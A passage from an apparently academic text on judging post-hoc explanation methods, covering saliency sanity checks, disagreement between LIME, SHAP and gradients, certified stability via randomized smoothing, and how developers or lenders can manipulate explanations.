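Distinct cases: d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′ ⇒ d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ)) > δ′

The tolerances depend on the context. Schuster and Boge apply the same pair of conditions to whole models: similar models should receive similar explanations, and distinct models should receive distinct ones. A method that gives the same explanation in every case meets the condition for similar cases but fails the one for distinct cases.

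As written, the condition for distinct cases is too strict, because a lender can refuse two very different people for the same reason. Schuster and Boge offer a probabilistic version:

Pr[ d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ)) < Δ | d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′ ] < λ

This lets some pairs of distinct cases share an explanation, as long as the proportion stays below λ.

Even the weaker version rejects some correct explanations. For the lender with a single linear formula, the gradient was (1, −2, 3) for every applicant and correct every time, but the probability in the condition is 1, so the gradient fails for any λ. Schuster and Boge would let λ vary, so that an analyst could mark out regions where explanations should coincide. But the analyst would already need to know something about the model's reasons to choose those regions. The similar-cases condition also rejects a correct explanation for the two-rule lender, because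 that explanation changes at 24 months. Failing either condition is a good reason to investigate a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is wrong.

### Random weights and shifted pixels

Two older experiments show how explanations can fail each condition. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest scores. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, because a map that doesn't change when the weights are replaced can't reflect what the network learned.

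Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last layer of filters. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same map no matter how many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible. That method multiplies gradients by the input, so the map can still resemble the image when the gradients are noise.

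Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. The maps that failed these tests closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in an image without using a model.

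Schuster and Boge overstate the random-weights result when they cite it as a failure by most saliency maps, since gradients and GradCAM passed. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images, so the original failure may have come partly from using images with only one obvious thing to highlight. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check the maps of its own image model.

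The experiment of Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, breaks the condition for similar cases. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a copy for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the constant b in each first-layer unit to cancel the shift m:

wᵀ(x + m) + (b − wᵀm) = wᵀx + b

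The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every image, and both were 98.3% accurate. Gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline for integrated gradients removed the difference for this shift, but a patterned shift changed the maps for every baseline tested.

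For example, if the lender records income in the loan formula as the difference from £40,000 and adds 40 to the formula, the applicant on £30,000 still scores 25. The gradient for income is still 1, but the gradient times the input changes from +30 to −10. Both numbers are calculated correctly, but the first compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, and the second with someone who earns £40,000. A reader who doesn't know which comparison the method makes could conclude either that income helped the application or that it hurt.

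| Method | Map after random weights (should change) | Map after constant shift (should stay the same) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Same | Same |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Signs change, outline remains | Changes |

Guided backpropagation is the clearest example of a method that meets one condition but fails the other. The gradient passes both tests, although it can still change sharply when the input barely changes.

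### Agreement between runs, methods and models

If nobody knows the true explanation, another option is to produce several explanations and see whether they agree. The simplest way is to rerun the same method, since the random sampling in LIME and SHAP makes their scores vary between runs. For example, the crude version of Shapley values compares each loan applicant with randomly drawn past applicants. If past incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, a score based on one draw has a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaging 100 draws reduces that to 2 points, and averaging 10,000 to 0.2.

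Agreement between runs shows that the sample was large enough, but the runs converge on whatever the method calculates, even if it is wrong. A user can also make every run identical by fixing the software's random seed. A sample size that works for one model may not work for another. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found that stable explanations required separate tuning for each trained model, even when the models shared a task and a design.

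Different methods often disagree even after sampling noise is removed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. They ran the sampling methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended.

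On records of American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and SHAP, which scored the same patches of the image, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know.

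Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and both measure rates of change. The gradient times the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, and both measure contributions. The two pairs disagreed with each other. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods that have the same goal. Different goals don't explain all the disagreement, though, because LIME and SHAP are both meant to score contributions and still conflict. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network predicted that a patient had diabetes. LIME counted the patient's body mass index in favour of that prediction, and SHAP counted it against.

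A Rashomon set contains every model whose error on a task is within a small tolerance of the best model's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of one crime. Models in the set can rely on different features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, although the models were almost equally accurate.

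Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ when two such models work differently, and match when they work in the same way. Schuster and Boge's condition for similar models can require the opposite. They suggest measuring the distance between models by comparing outputs, so two models with nearly identical outputs need similar explanations even if one uses race and the other uses criminal history. They do allow that a measure may sometimes need to consider a model's internal design. If the question is why this particular model refused someone, Rawal and colleagues are right, and agreement with other models is irrelevant.

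Their experiment covers models that work in the same way but receive different explanations. They took models of credit and crime that decided by sex or race alone and altered them so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead, while the decisions on realistic inputs still depended on sex or race. They then checked whether three quality measures scored the true explanation above the false ones. Their own measure, AXE, takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on that feature, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case in question. AXE preferred the true explanation in all ten tests. Of two older measures, which alter features and observe the output, one failed three of the tests and the other failed seven. But if a feature tracked race exactly, AXE would score it as highly as race, even if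 the model ignored it.

Agreement across models is more useful for learning about the world than for explaining one model's decision. Hancox-Li cites work on the defendant data in which models that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history, and vice versa. Presenting any one of those models as the explanation would misdescribe the data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which studies models that predict driving actions, suggests a consensus explanation built from the features that are most consistently important across good models. That consensus could still be wrong about the model that made a given decision.

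### Independent methods and shared errors

The argument for trusting agreement between methods is statistical. Hancox-Li explains that when several independent methods reach the same result, it is wrong only if all of them are wrong, so the chance of error is the product of their individual chances. Three such methods that each fail 20% of the time will all fail in 0.8% of cases.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that they are correct if wrong answers tend to differ. Suppose two methods each name the most important of seven features correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other six. They agree on the right feature in 49% of cases and on the same wrong one in 1.5%, so when they agree, they are right 97% of the time.

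This depends on the methods erring independently, and Hancox-Li leaves open what counts as independent. Suppose instead that a shared flaw makes both methods name the same wrong feature in 20% of cases, and that they err independently in the rest, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. When they agree, they are now right only 75% of the time. If ten methods with the same flaw all agreed, they would be right only 51% of the time, because ten fallible methods seldom all agree in the cases the flaw doesn't affect, so the flaw would account for a larger share of the agreements.

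Explanation methods can agree because they share flaws. LIME and SHAP both query the model on altered inputs that may look nothing like real data, and many methods give credit to suppressor variables, inputs that help a model only by cancelling noise in other inputs. Two methods can also be mathematically equivalent in some cases. Adebayo and colleagues mention a proof that, for a simple type of ReLU network, DeepLIFT gives the same result as the gradient times the input. Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does.

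Schuster and Boge anticipate the objection that methods can agree for the wrong reasons. For two methods E and Ê, with φ converting the output of one into the form of the other, they require agreement on the same case:

d(E(z), φ(Ê(z))) < ε

They also require that the methods rarely agree when they explain distinct cases:

Pr[ d(E(zᵢ), φ(Ê(zⱼ))) < Δ | d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > γ ] < λ

This condition rules out methods that agree whatever the input is, such as two constant explanations. It doesn't rule out two edge detectors, whose outputs agree on the same photograph and differ between photographs even though neither uses the model. The version that compares distinct models does rule them out, because their output stays the same when the model changes.

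Some shared errors pass every version. Imagine two methods that calculate the gradient correctly and then swap the scores for income and debt. For the linear lender, both return (−2, 1, 3), which implies that more debt raises an applicant's score. If T stands for the swap, then

d(T E(zᵢ), T E(zⱼ)) = d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ))

for ordinary distance. The swapped explanations are exactly as stable and as distinct as the correct ones, across cases and across models, and the two methods agree perfectly. Every one of Schuster and Boge's conditions compares explanations only with one another, so none can detect the swap. The probabilistic version just changes how often explanations may coincide.

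Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and they leave it to future experiments to find out how often explanations that meet their conditions are right. But they also hold that consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy, because the true explanation is unknown. That is too pessimistic, because anyone who can query the model can check an explanation's predictions against its output. For example, adding £1,000 to the applicant's income raises the score by one point, but the swapped explanation predicts a fall of two.

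## Guaranteeing stability by adding noise and voting

Testing a sample of nearby inputs can miss the worst one, but a guarantee must cover every change within some distance. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that researchers have mature tools for giving such guarantees about a model's outputs but hardly any for explanations.

Most existing tools for guaranteeing stable explanations adapt a method designed for model outputs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run any classifier on many noisy copies of an input and return the most common class. They prove that this answer cannot change when the input changes by less than a distance they can calculate. The same procedure works with an explanation method in place of the classifier.

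### Averaging the gradient of the max model

SmoothGrad, the averaged gradient, is the simplest case. With normally distributed noise e of standard deviation σ, it returns

Ē(x) = average of E(x + e)

For f = max(x₁, x₂), each noisy copy gives the gradient (1, 0) if its first input is larger and (0, 1) otherwise. The first entry of the average is therefore the probability that x₁ stays ahead after the noise. The noise on the difference x₁ − x₂ has standard deviation σ√2, so this probability is

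p = Φ((x₁ − x₂) / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

With σ = 0.1, the input (1.01, 1.00) gives p = Φ(0.01/0.141) = 0.528 and an averaged gradient of (0.528, 0.472), while (1.00, 1.01) gives an averaged gradient of (0.472, 0.528). These explanations are 0.080 apart and the inputs are 0.014 apart, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 5.6. The averaged gradient's ratio never exceeds 1/(σ√π), which is also about 5.6, even near the line x₁ = x₂, and doubling σ would halve this bound.

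However, the averaged gradient describes the model less accurately, because it gives x₂ almost half the credit at (1.01, 1.00), where only x₁ affects the output. As with softplus, it is the exact gradient of another function. Here that function is the average of max over noisy inputs, which returns 1.06 at this point, while max itself returns 1.01.

### From averages to votes

Averaged scores are hard to certify for a whole image. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tried to guarantee how many of an image's highest-scoring pixels would stay among the highest. An average over a finite number of noisy copies contains some error, and the errors for all 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet photograph have to be bounded at once. With the usual 50 copies, two scores had to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 for their order to be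 guaranteed. With 8,192 copies, the required difference fell to about 0.06, but the guarantees were still too weak to be useful.

Levine and colleagues got useful guarantees when they set the highest-scoring pixels in each map to one and the rest to zero before averaging. This probably helps because raw scores cluster near zero, while yes-or-no votes spread out.

Their guarantee gives one number for the whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately:

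1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute the explanation of every copy.
3. In each explanation, mark the highest-scoring K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
4. Count the votes for each pixel.
5. Certify the majority label if its share of the vote exceeds a threshold τ, and abstain otherwise.

The abstentions come from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, in which Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) certified models that label every pixel of a street scene. Without abstentions, a single unstable pixel can invalidate the guarantee for the whole image.

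### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies marks a pixel as important, and someone then changes the image by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by d, and the pixel may lose votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that it loses the most when a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift, separates the copies that vote "important" from those that vote "unimportant". Such a boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The shift brings the centre d/σ standard deviations closer to it, so the new share of votes is at least

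Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every certified pixel has p above τ, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674 and R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The argument does not depend on how the explanation method works, so it applies to any method.

The max model is the worst case because its boundary, the line x₁ = x₂, is flat. Suppose σ = 0.1, τ = 0.75, and each noisy copy votes for the larger input. At (1.01, 1.00), x₁ gets only 0.528 of the vote, which is below τ, so the method abstains. At (1.10, 1.00), x₁ gets 0.76, so the method certifies it within a radius of 0.067, slightly less than the distance of 0.071 to the line where the answer changes.

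Within the certified radius, a certified "important" result cannot become "unimportant", but it can become an abstention. This is because the proof keeps the vote above one half but not necessarily above τ. For example, the point (1.07, 1.03) lies within the certified radius of (1.10, 1.00), but the vote there is 0.61, so the method abstains. Fischer and colleagues, and later Anani and colleagues, state the theorem slightly too strongly, as if a certified pixel would get the same result at every nearby image.

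A radius of 0.10 is also small for an image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, it allows one value to change by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, or 100 values to change by about 2.5 levels each. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by one level gives a distance of 1.5. The certificates therefore don't cover the kind of change that Ghorbani and colleagues tested, which shifted every pixel slightly.

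Nobody can compute the true share p for a large network, so the method estimates it from n votes and applies a statistical test. Anani and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that any certificate in the image is wrong. The simplest way to stay within this limit is to divide the 0.1% among the 50,176 pixels. With 100 votes, at least 96 must then agree to certify that the true share exceeds 75%. A pixel can therefore go uncertified because its vote is close or because the sample is too small.

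With τ = 0.95, even 100 matching votes aren't enough to certify a pixel, because a pixel with a true share of exactly 95% would produce them 0.6% of the time. This is why the certified share fell to zero for every explanation method when Anani and colleagues tried this threshold.

### Twelve explanation methods on ImageNet

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 noisy copies, with σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and R = 0.10, except when varying these settings. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified the chosen photographs correctly with high confidence, so the results may be worse on harder images.

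Five of the methods pass information back from the output: gradients, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, the gradient times the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer. Another five, including CAM and Grad-CAM, weight the network's internal feature maps. The last two, occlusion and RISE, cover parts of the image and observe the output. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, and RISE uses thousands of random masks. Anani and colleagues applied each method to the input pixels and to the network's final spatial layer, where they stretched a coarse grid of scores over the image. They did not apply LRP or CAM to the transformer.

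At the input layer of ResNet-18, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and LRP came second. The other four methods that work back from the output had almost no certified pixels. All methods did better at the final layer, so coarser maps account for much of the gain in stability. Raising the radius to 0.17 or 0.22 required more noise and lowered the certified share for most methods.

The certified share can be misleading because it also counts pixels certified as unimportant. Suppose a method gave every noisy copy completely random scores. With K = 5%, each pixel would be unimportant in 95% of the copies on average, and about 44% of pixels would get the 96 matching votes needed for a certificate.

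In the experiment, gradients and guided backpropagation had the highest certified shares at the final layer of ResNet-18, but their maps were almost constant grid patterns. Anani and colleagues tested localisation by joining four photographs of different classes into a square and measuring how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the photograph of the class they were explaining. Both methods did no better than chance at the final layer. At the input layer, with K at 10%, RISE, LRP and occlusion placed nearly all their certified pixels in the correct photograph.

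Abstaining can improve localisation. At the input layer, gradient-based methods scored higher on certified pixels than on their original maps, perhaps because the vote discarded misplaced pixels. At the final layer, only RISE improved, and the others scored about the same. However, a high score can come from very few pixels. Plain gradients localised well at the input layer but had almost no certified pixels there.

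To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important from images, starting with the most important, and measured how ResNet-18's confidence changed. At the input layer, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drops and Grad-CAM the smallest. At the final layer, most methods changed the network's prediction after one deletion, including the two that produced meaningless grid patterns. They suspect that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the network wherever the grid lies. The test compares certified maps only with one another, so it doesn't show whether certification made any map more or less faithful.

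### A guarantee about revealing more features

The other sense of "stability", which *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also describes, concerns changes in the model's prediction, not in the explanation. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that a transformer classifies as a goldfish. The transformer still predicts "goldfish" when given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP selects, but it predicts "axolotl" when one more patch is added.

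Let x_S be the input with every feature outside the set S replaced by zero. Xue and colleagues call the explanation S stable if

class of f(x_S′) = class of f(x_S) for every S′ that contains S

They call it incrementally stable with radius r if this holds whenever S′ adds at most r features. The condition concerns one explanation of one input and doesn't compare explanations of neighbouring inputs.

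The refused loan applicant scored 25 and needed 40. If the explanation is "income", the model receives only the income and gives a score of 30, which is a refusal. Revealing the five years in the job raises the score by 15 points to 45, which is an approval, so "income" isn't stable even with radius 1. "Debt" is fully stable, because every combination that includes it leads to a refusal. Both were sufficient explanations earlier, when debt could vary by only £5,000. The result for "income" differs here because hiding the debt sets it to zero, which is outside that range.

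Checking every possible addition is rarely feasible. If an explanation selects 16 of an image's 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to reveal the others, or about 281 trillion. Xue and colleagues avoid the search by changing the model. Their multiplicative smoothing runs the model on randomly masked copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ, and averages the class probabilities. Revealing one more feature makes no difference to the copies that drop it anyway, so it can change any class probability by at most λ. The leading class A can lose λ and its nearest rival B can gain λ, which gives

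r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, r is 2.8, so revealing two more patches cannot change the prediction. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so r cannot exceed 1/(2λ). The guarantee therefore covers at most four patches when λ = 1/8, and not even one when λ is above 1/2.

If the model dropped each of the 64 patches independently, an exact average would need 2⁶⁴ masks. But the proof doesn't require independence, so Xue and colleagues linked the random choices to leave only 64 possible masks. The average is then exact after 64 model calls, and the guarantee has no chance of statistical error.

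A small λ lowers accuracy because it hides most of the input. Accuracy fell most for ResNet-50 and less for the two transformers tested. The guarantee is conservative, since an automated search on 250 photographs often failed to change the prediction, even with additions covering up to half of the picture.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* requires the prediction to stay the same for most additions instead of every addition. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when S′ is chosen at random from all the sets that add at most r features to S. For "income" in the loan example, the rate is 2/3 at r = 1, because the prediction stays the same when nothing or the debt is added but changes when the years in the job are added.

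Someone can estimate this rate by sampling, without smoothing the model. To get within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples N has to satisfy

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this takes 150 model calls, however many features the input has. If the prediction stays the same in 22 out of 22 samples, we can be 90% confident that at most a tenth of the possible additions would change it.

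An explanation can have a high stability rate even if adding a single patch would change the prediction. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, and one of the remaining 147 changes the prediction whenever it is added. Only 147 of the 10,879 ways to add at most two patches include it, so the stability rate is still 98.6%. The paper acknowledges that such guarantees may not be enough when the stakes are high.

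Its experiments covered 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets and used the top quarter of features as the explanation. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, generally raised the stability rate and reduced accuracy only slightly.

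### What the guarantees cost

Certifying a map by voting multiplies the computation needed for an explanation by the number of noisy copies. RISE uses 6,000 masks for one explanation, so 100 copies take 600,000 model calls. The other two guarantees need far less computation, though their figures leave out producing the explanation itself.

| Guarantee | Calls per input | What it applies to | What the user gives up |
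|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel votes | 100 explanations | The majority vote, not the original map | Exact scores, and a label for every abstaining pixel |
| Multiplicative smoothing | 64 model calls | The smoothed model | Accuracy, and any guarantee beyond 1/(2λ) features |
| Stability rate | 150 model calls | The original model | Protection against rare exceptions |

None of these certificates shows that an explanation is true. A method that swaps the scores for income and debt would have the same certified radius as one that scores them correctly.

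Stability is more useful to someone who already knows that the scores are correct gradients. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that knowing a gradient is locally stable can make it informative about the model when it otherwise wouldn't be. On its own, a gradient at one point rules out almost no behaviour a short step away. But if the gradient can change by at most L per unit of distance, the output at distance d differs from a straight-line prediction by at most Ld²/2. For the averaged max function, L is 5.6, so a prediction for a step of 0.05 is off by at most 0.007. This limit applies only to the averaged function, whose output at (1.01, 1.00) is 0.05 higher than the real model's.

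## Who can manipulate an explanation and what limits them

Stability certificates assume that the model, the data and the explainer stay fixed while the input changes. A lender that wants to hide discrimination can do so without changing the input, by retraining the model, choosing a favorable comparison group for the Shapley values or switching to another explanation method. The certificates would not detect these changes.

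### What a claim of resilience has to name

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a review of attacks on explanations, describe an attacker by what they know, what they can change, which constraints bind them and what they want. Adding the recipient's means of detection gives a definition of resilience. Let c be a change to the input x, the data D, the model f or the explainer E. An explanation method is resilient against a given party if

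for every c in C that satisfies K: c misleads ⇒ T detects c

C is the set of changes the party can make, and K is what must stay the same for the manipulation to go unnoticed, usually the predictions. "Misleads" is the party's measure of success, and T is whatever check the recipient can run. A method can be resilient for one choice of these four and useless for another, so calling a method resilient means little without specifying them.

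Even "the predictions stay the same" can mean two things. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish a manipulated model f′ that is about as accurate as f from one that makes the same decisions:

accuracy(f) − accuracy(f′) ≤ ε

Pr[ f(x) ≠ f′(x) ] ≤ ε

The second condition is much stricter. Two models that each classify 90% of loan applicants correctly can disagree on 20% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people.

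Attackers also differ in what they count as success. One may want the explanation to move as far as possible from the original, while another wants it to match a chosen target. A lender hiding its use of race needs less than either, because it only has to lower the score the explanation gives to race.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews over 50 papers and sorts attacks on explanations by what changes and what stays fixed.

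| Party | What they change | What usually stays the same | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who supplies the input | x, slightly | The model, the explainer and the prediction | A different explanation |
| Someone who supplies training data | D, and through it f | The model's apparent quality | Different explanations, sometimes only for chosen inputs |
| Someone who supplies the explainer's comparison data | The reference group | The model | A sensitive feature looks unimportant |
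| The developer | f | Decisions on real cases | A biased model looks fair |
| The explanation provider | E or its settings | The model | A convenient account of the same decision |

Researchers have shown five ways to manipulate explanations. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. altered image explanations with barely visible changes to the image. Poisoned training data can leave a network's explanations normal until a particular pattern appears in the input. A biased choice of comparison data can lower the apparent importance of a sensitive feature in SHAP. Developers have retrained networks to change the explanations across a whole test set with almost no effect on accuracy. Misleading summaries that closely matched a model's outputs changed how much people trusted the model.

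The parties need different kinds of access. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, note that most attacks on the input require the model's weights, which makes developers and insiders more likely attackers than ordinary users. The explanation provider needs the least access, since controlling the explainer is enough. The real model can still make every decision, so testing its predictions would not reveal the manipulation.

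Max-sensitivity, the worst-case measure of stability, covers only the first row of the table because it keeps f and E fixed. A lender who replaces f with f′ changes the explanation from E(f, x) to E(f′, x) without changing x. Noppel and Wressnegger's own hierarchy of robustness conditions has the same limit, since each condition compares the explanations of two inputs.

An outsider who can alter the input, for example to disguise a fraudulent payment, may want to change the classification while keeping the explanation ordinary. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that stable explanations help this attacker. A defender could require the explanation to change whenever the predicted class does, but that would help an attacker who wants to disrupt both, so the defender has to choose which attacker to stop.

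### A model that treats unrealistic inputs differently

LIME and SHAP query the model on altered versions of the input, many of which no real person would submit. For example, to measure how much a large house's price contributes, SHAP replaces it with prices from other houses, which creates large houses at very low prices (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021, *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*). A developer can build a model that decides by race for realistic applicants and by something harmless for unrealistic ones. The paper's title refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road.

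Suppose a lender uses a model that refuses everyone from one racial group and accepts everyone else. The application form records race, whether the person applied online, and nine financial figures, such as monthly pay, yearly pay and tax, which are always consistent with each other for a real person. When the figures are inconsistent, the model ignores race and refuses online applications instead. One refused applicant belongs to the group and applied online. The explainer compares her with an accepted applicant who is outside the group and did not apply online.

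To compute Shapley values, the explainer copies her entries onto the other applicant's form one at a time, in every possible order. Race changes the output only if it is copied before or after all nine financial figures, which happens in 20% of orders. Applying online changes the output in the other 80%. Race therefore scores 0.2, applying online scores 0.8, and the financial figures score zero. If only two figures had to fit together, race would score 0.67, so the deception gets easier as more features depend on one another.

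No real applicant's result ever depended on applying online. Yet the scores are the correct Shapley values for this model and this comparison, and a larger sample would not change them. The difficulty is general. Let Q be the set of inputs that the explainer queries. If it learns about the model only through those queries, then, with the same random draws,

f(z) = g(z) for every z in Q ⇒ E(f, x) = E(g, x)

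The explanation therefore fits every model that behaves like f on Q, including models that treat real applicants in opposite ways.

The explanation is true of mixtures of two people's forms, but false if read as a statement about how the lender treats people. A lender that reported "on mixtures of two people's forms, applying online matters four times as much as race" would be telling the truth, and any regulator who read it would start asking questions. Whether an explanation misleads depends on which inputs it is said to describe, just as a sufficient explanation depends on its ranges. The definition of resilience should therefore require a claim of resilience to name those inputs too.

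Whoever supplies the sample of "realistic" cases can shape the explanation by choosing which cases to include. If the sample includes only people who resemble past applicants, the explanation may not describe how the model treats someone with an unusual but genuine history.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested explanations of a model built to hide its use of race. SHAP ranked race as the most important feature in 4% of its explanations and ranked an irrelevant decoy feature first in 87%. The paper's own method ranked race first in 90.5% of its explanations.

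### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

A provider can also mislead without altering the model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations can't serve their legal purposes when the parties involved have opposed interests. In their reading of European data-protection law and the then-draft EU AI Act, explanations are supposed to build trust and let people contest decisions or get a better outcome next time. An explanation has to be true to serve any of these purposes.

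Bordt and colleagues base their argument on the opposed interests of those who give explanations and those who receive them. A bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to give real insight. They don't extend this argument to debugging, scientific research or, for the most part, medical diagnosis, where everyone involved wants the same thing. Even a bank and its customers are opposed only to a degree, because the bank may want a refused applicant to come back with better finances. Bordt and colleagues also observe that a provider in a long exchange has a reason to be accurate, since it would later lose trust over a false explanation, though this holds only if someone eventually discovers that the explanation was false.

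The next premise is that many explanations fit one decision and no unique true reason exists. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a dataset of German bank clients. They also applied four explanation methods to one prediction about a person's income and got clearly different scores. The scores may differ because the methods measure different things, as the gradient and Shapley values did for the refused loan. Bordt and colleagues say this is their point, because nothing obliges the provider to answer one question instead of another.

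The ambiguity of an explanation is partly a fault of the rules, because a regulator could specify the question it must answer. "Why was I refused?" has many answers, but "What is the smallest rise in income that would have changed the decision?" has at most one. Having several answers can also help the applicant, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou acknowledge in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, provided the applicant receives more than one.

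Goethals and colleagues list three ways a provider can choose which explanation to give without changing the model or data. The provider can switch methods, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that involves chance until it gives a convenient answer. Each resulting explanation is still technically correct. If a single run has a 10% chance of ranking a harmless feature first, 22 runs give the provider a 90% chance of getting at least one such explanation.

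The lender can also change the explanation, while keeping every score correct, by choosing a different comparison group. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant with an income of £30,000 scored −10 for income, −4 for debt and −3 for years in the job. If the lender instead compares her with a group that earns £31,000, owes £2,000 and has six years in the job, her scores become −1, −16 and −3, and the main reason for the refusal changes from income to debt.

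Rules could remove much of this freedom, and Bordt and colleagues concede that some settings have principled defaults and that tests can rule out unreasonable methods. The choice of model is harder to regulate. On a diabetes dataset, they trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) whose predictions agreed 94% of the time, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for the two models. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model of German bank clients also worked for another. A developer can deploy whichever model gives the explanations they prefer, and an examiner would struggle to argue that the choice was improper.

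The last premise is that the recipient can't tell whether an explanation has been manipulated. An applicant who sees one explanation has nothing to compare it with. Looking at explanations may not even reveal whether a model has learned anything. On breast-cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An examiner who can query the model can check whether an explanation is consistent with it, and one who can read the code may find deliberate manipulation.

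Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can query the model doesn't need the provider's explanations, because she can test the decisions for discrimination directly. This is a convincing argument against relying on the provider's explanations, but not against using explanation methods, because an examiner with 100 features to investigate could run SHAP herself to find out where to look. Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests might resemble explanation algorithms, but say the important thing is that she designs and runs them. Their argument is therefore mainly about who controls the explainer. It is strongest for the individual applicant, who cannot query the model and receives only what the lender sends.

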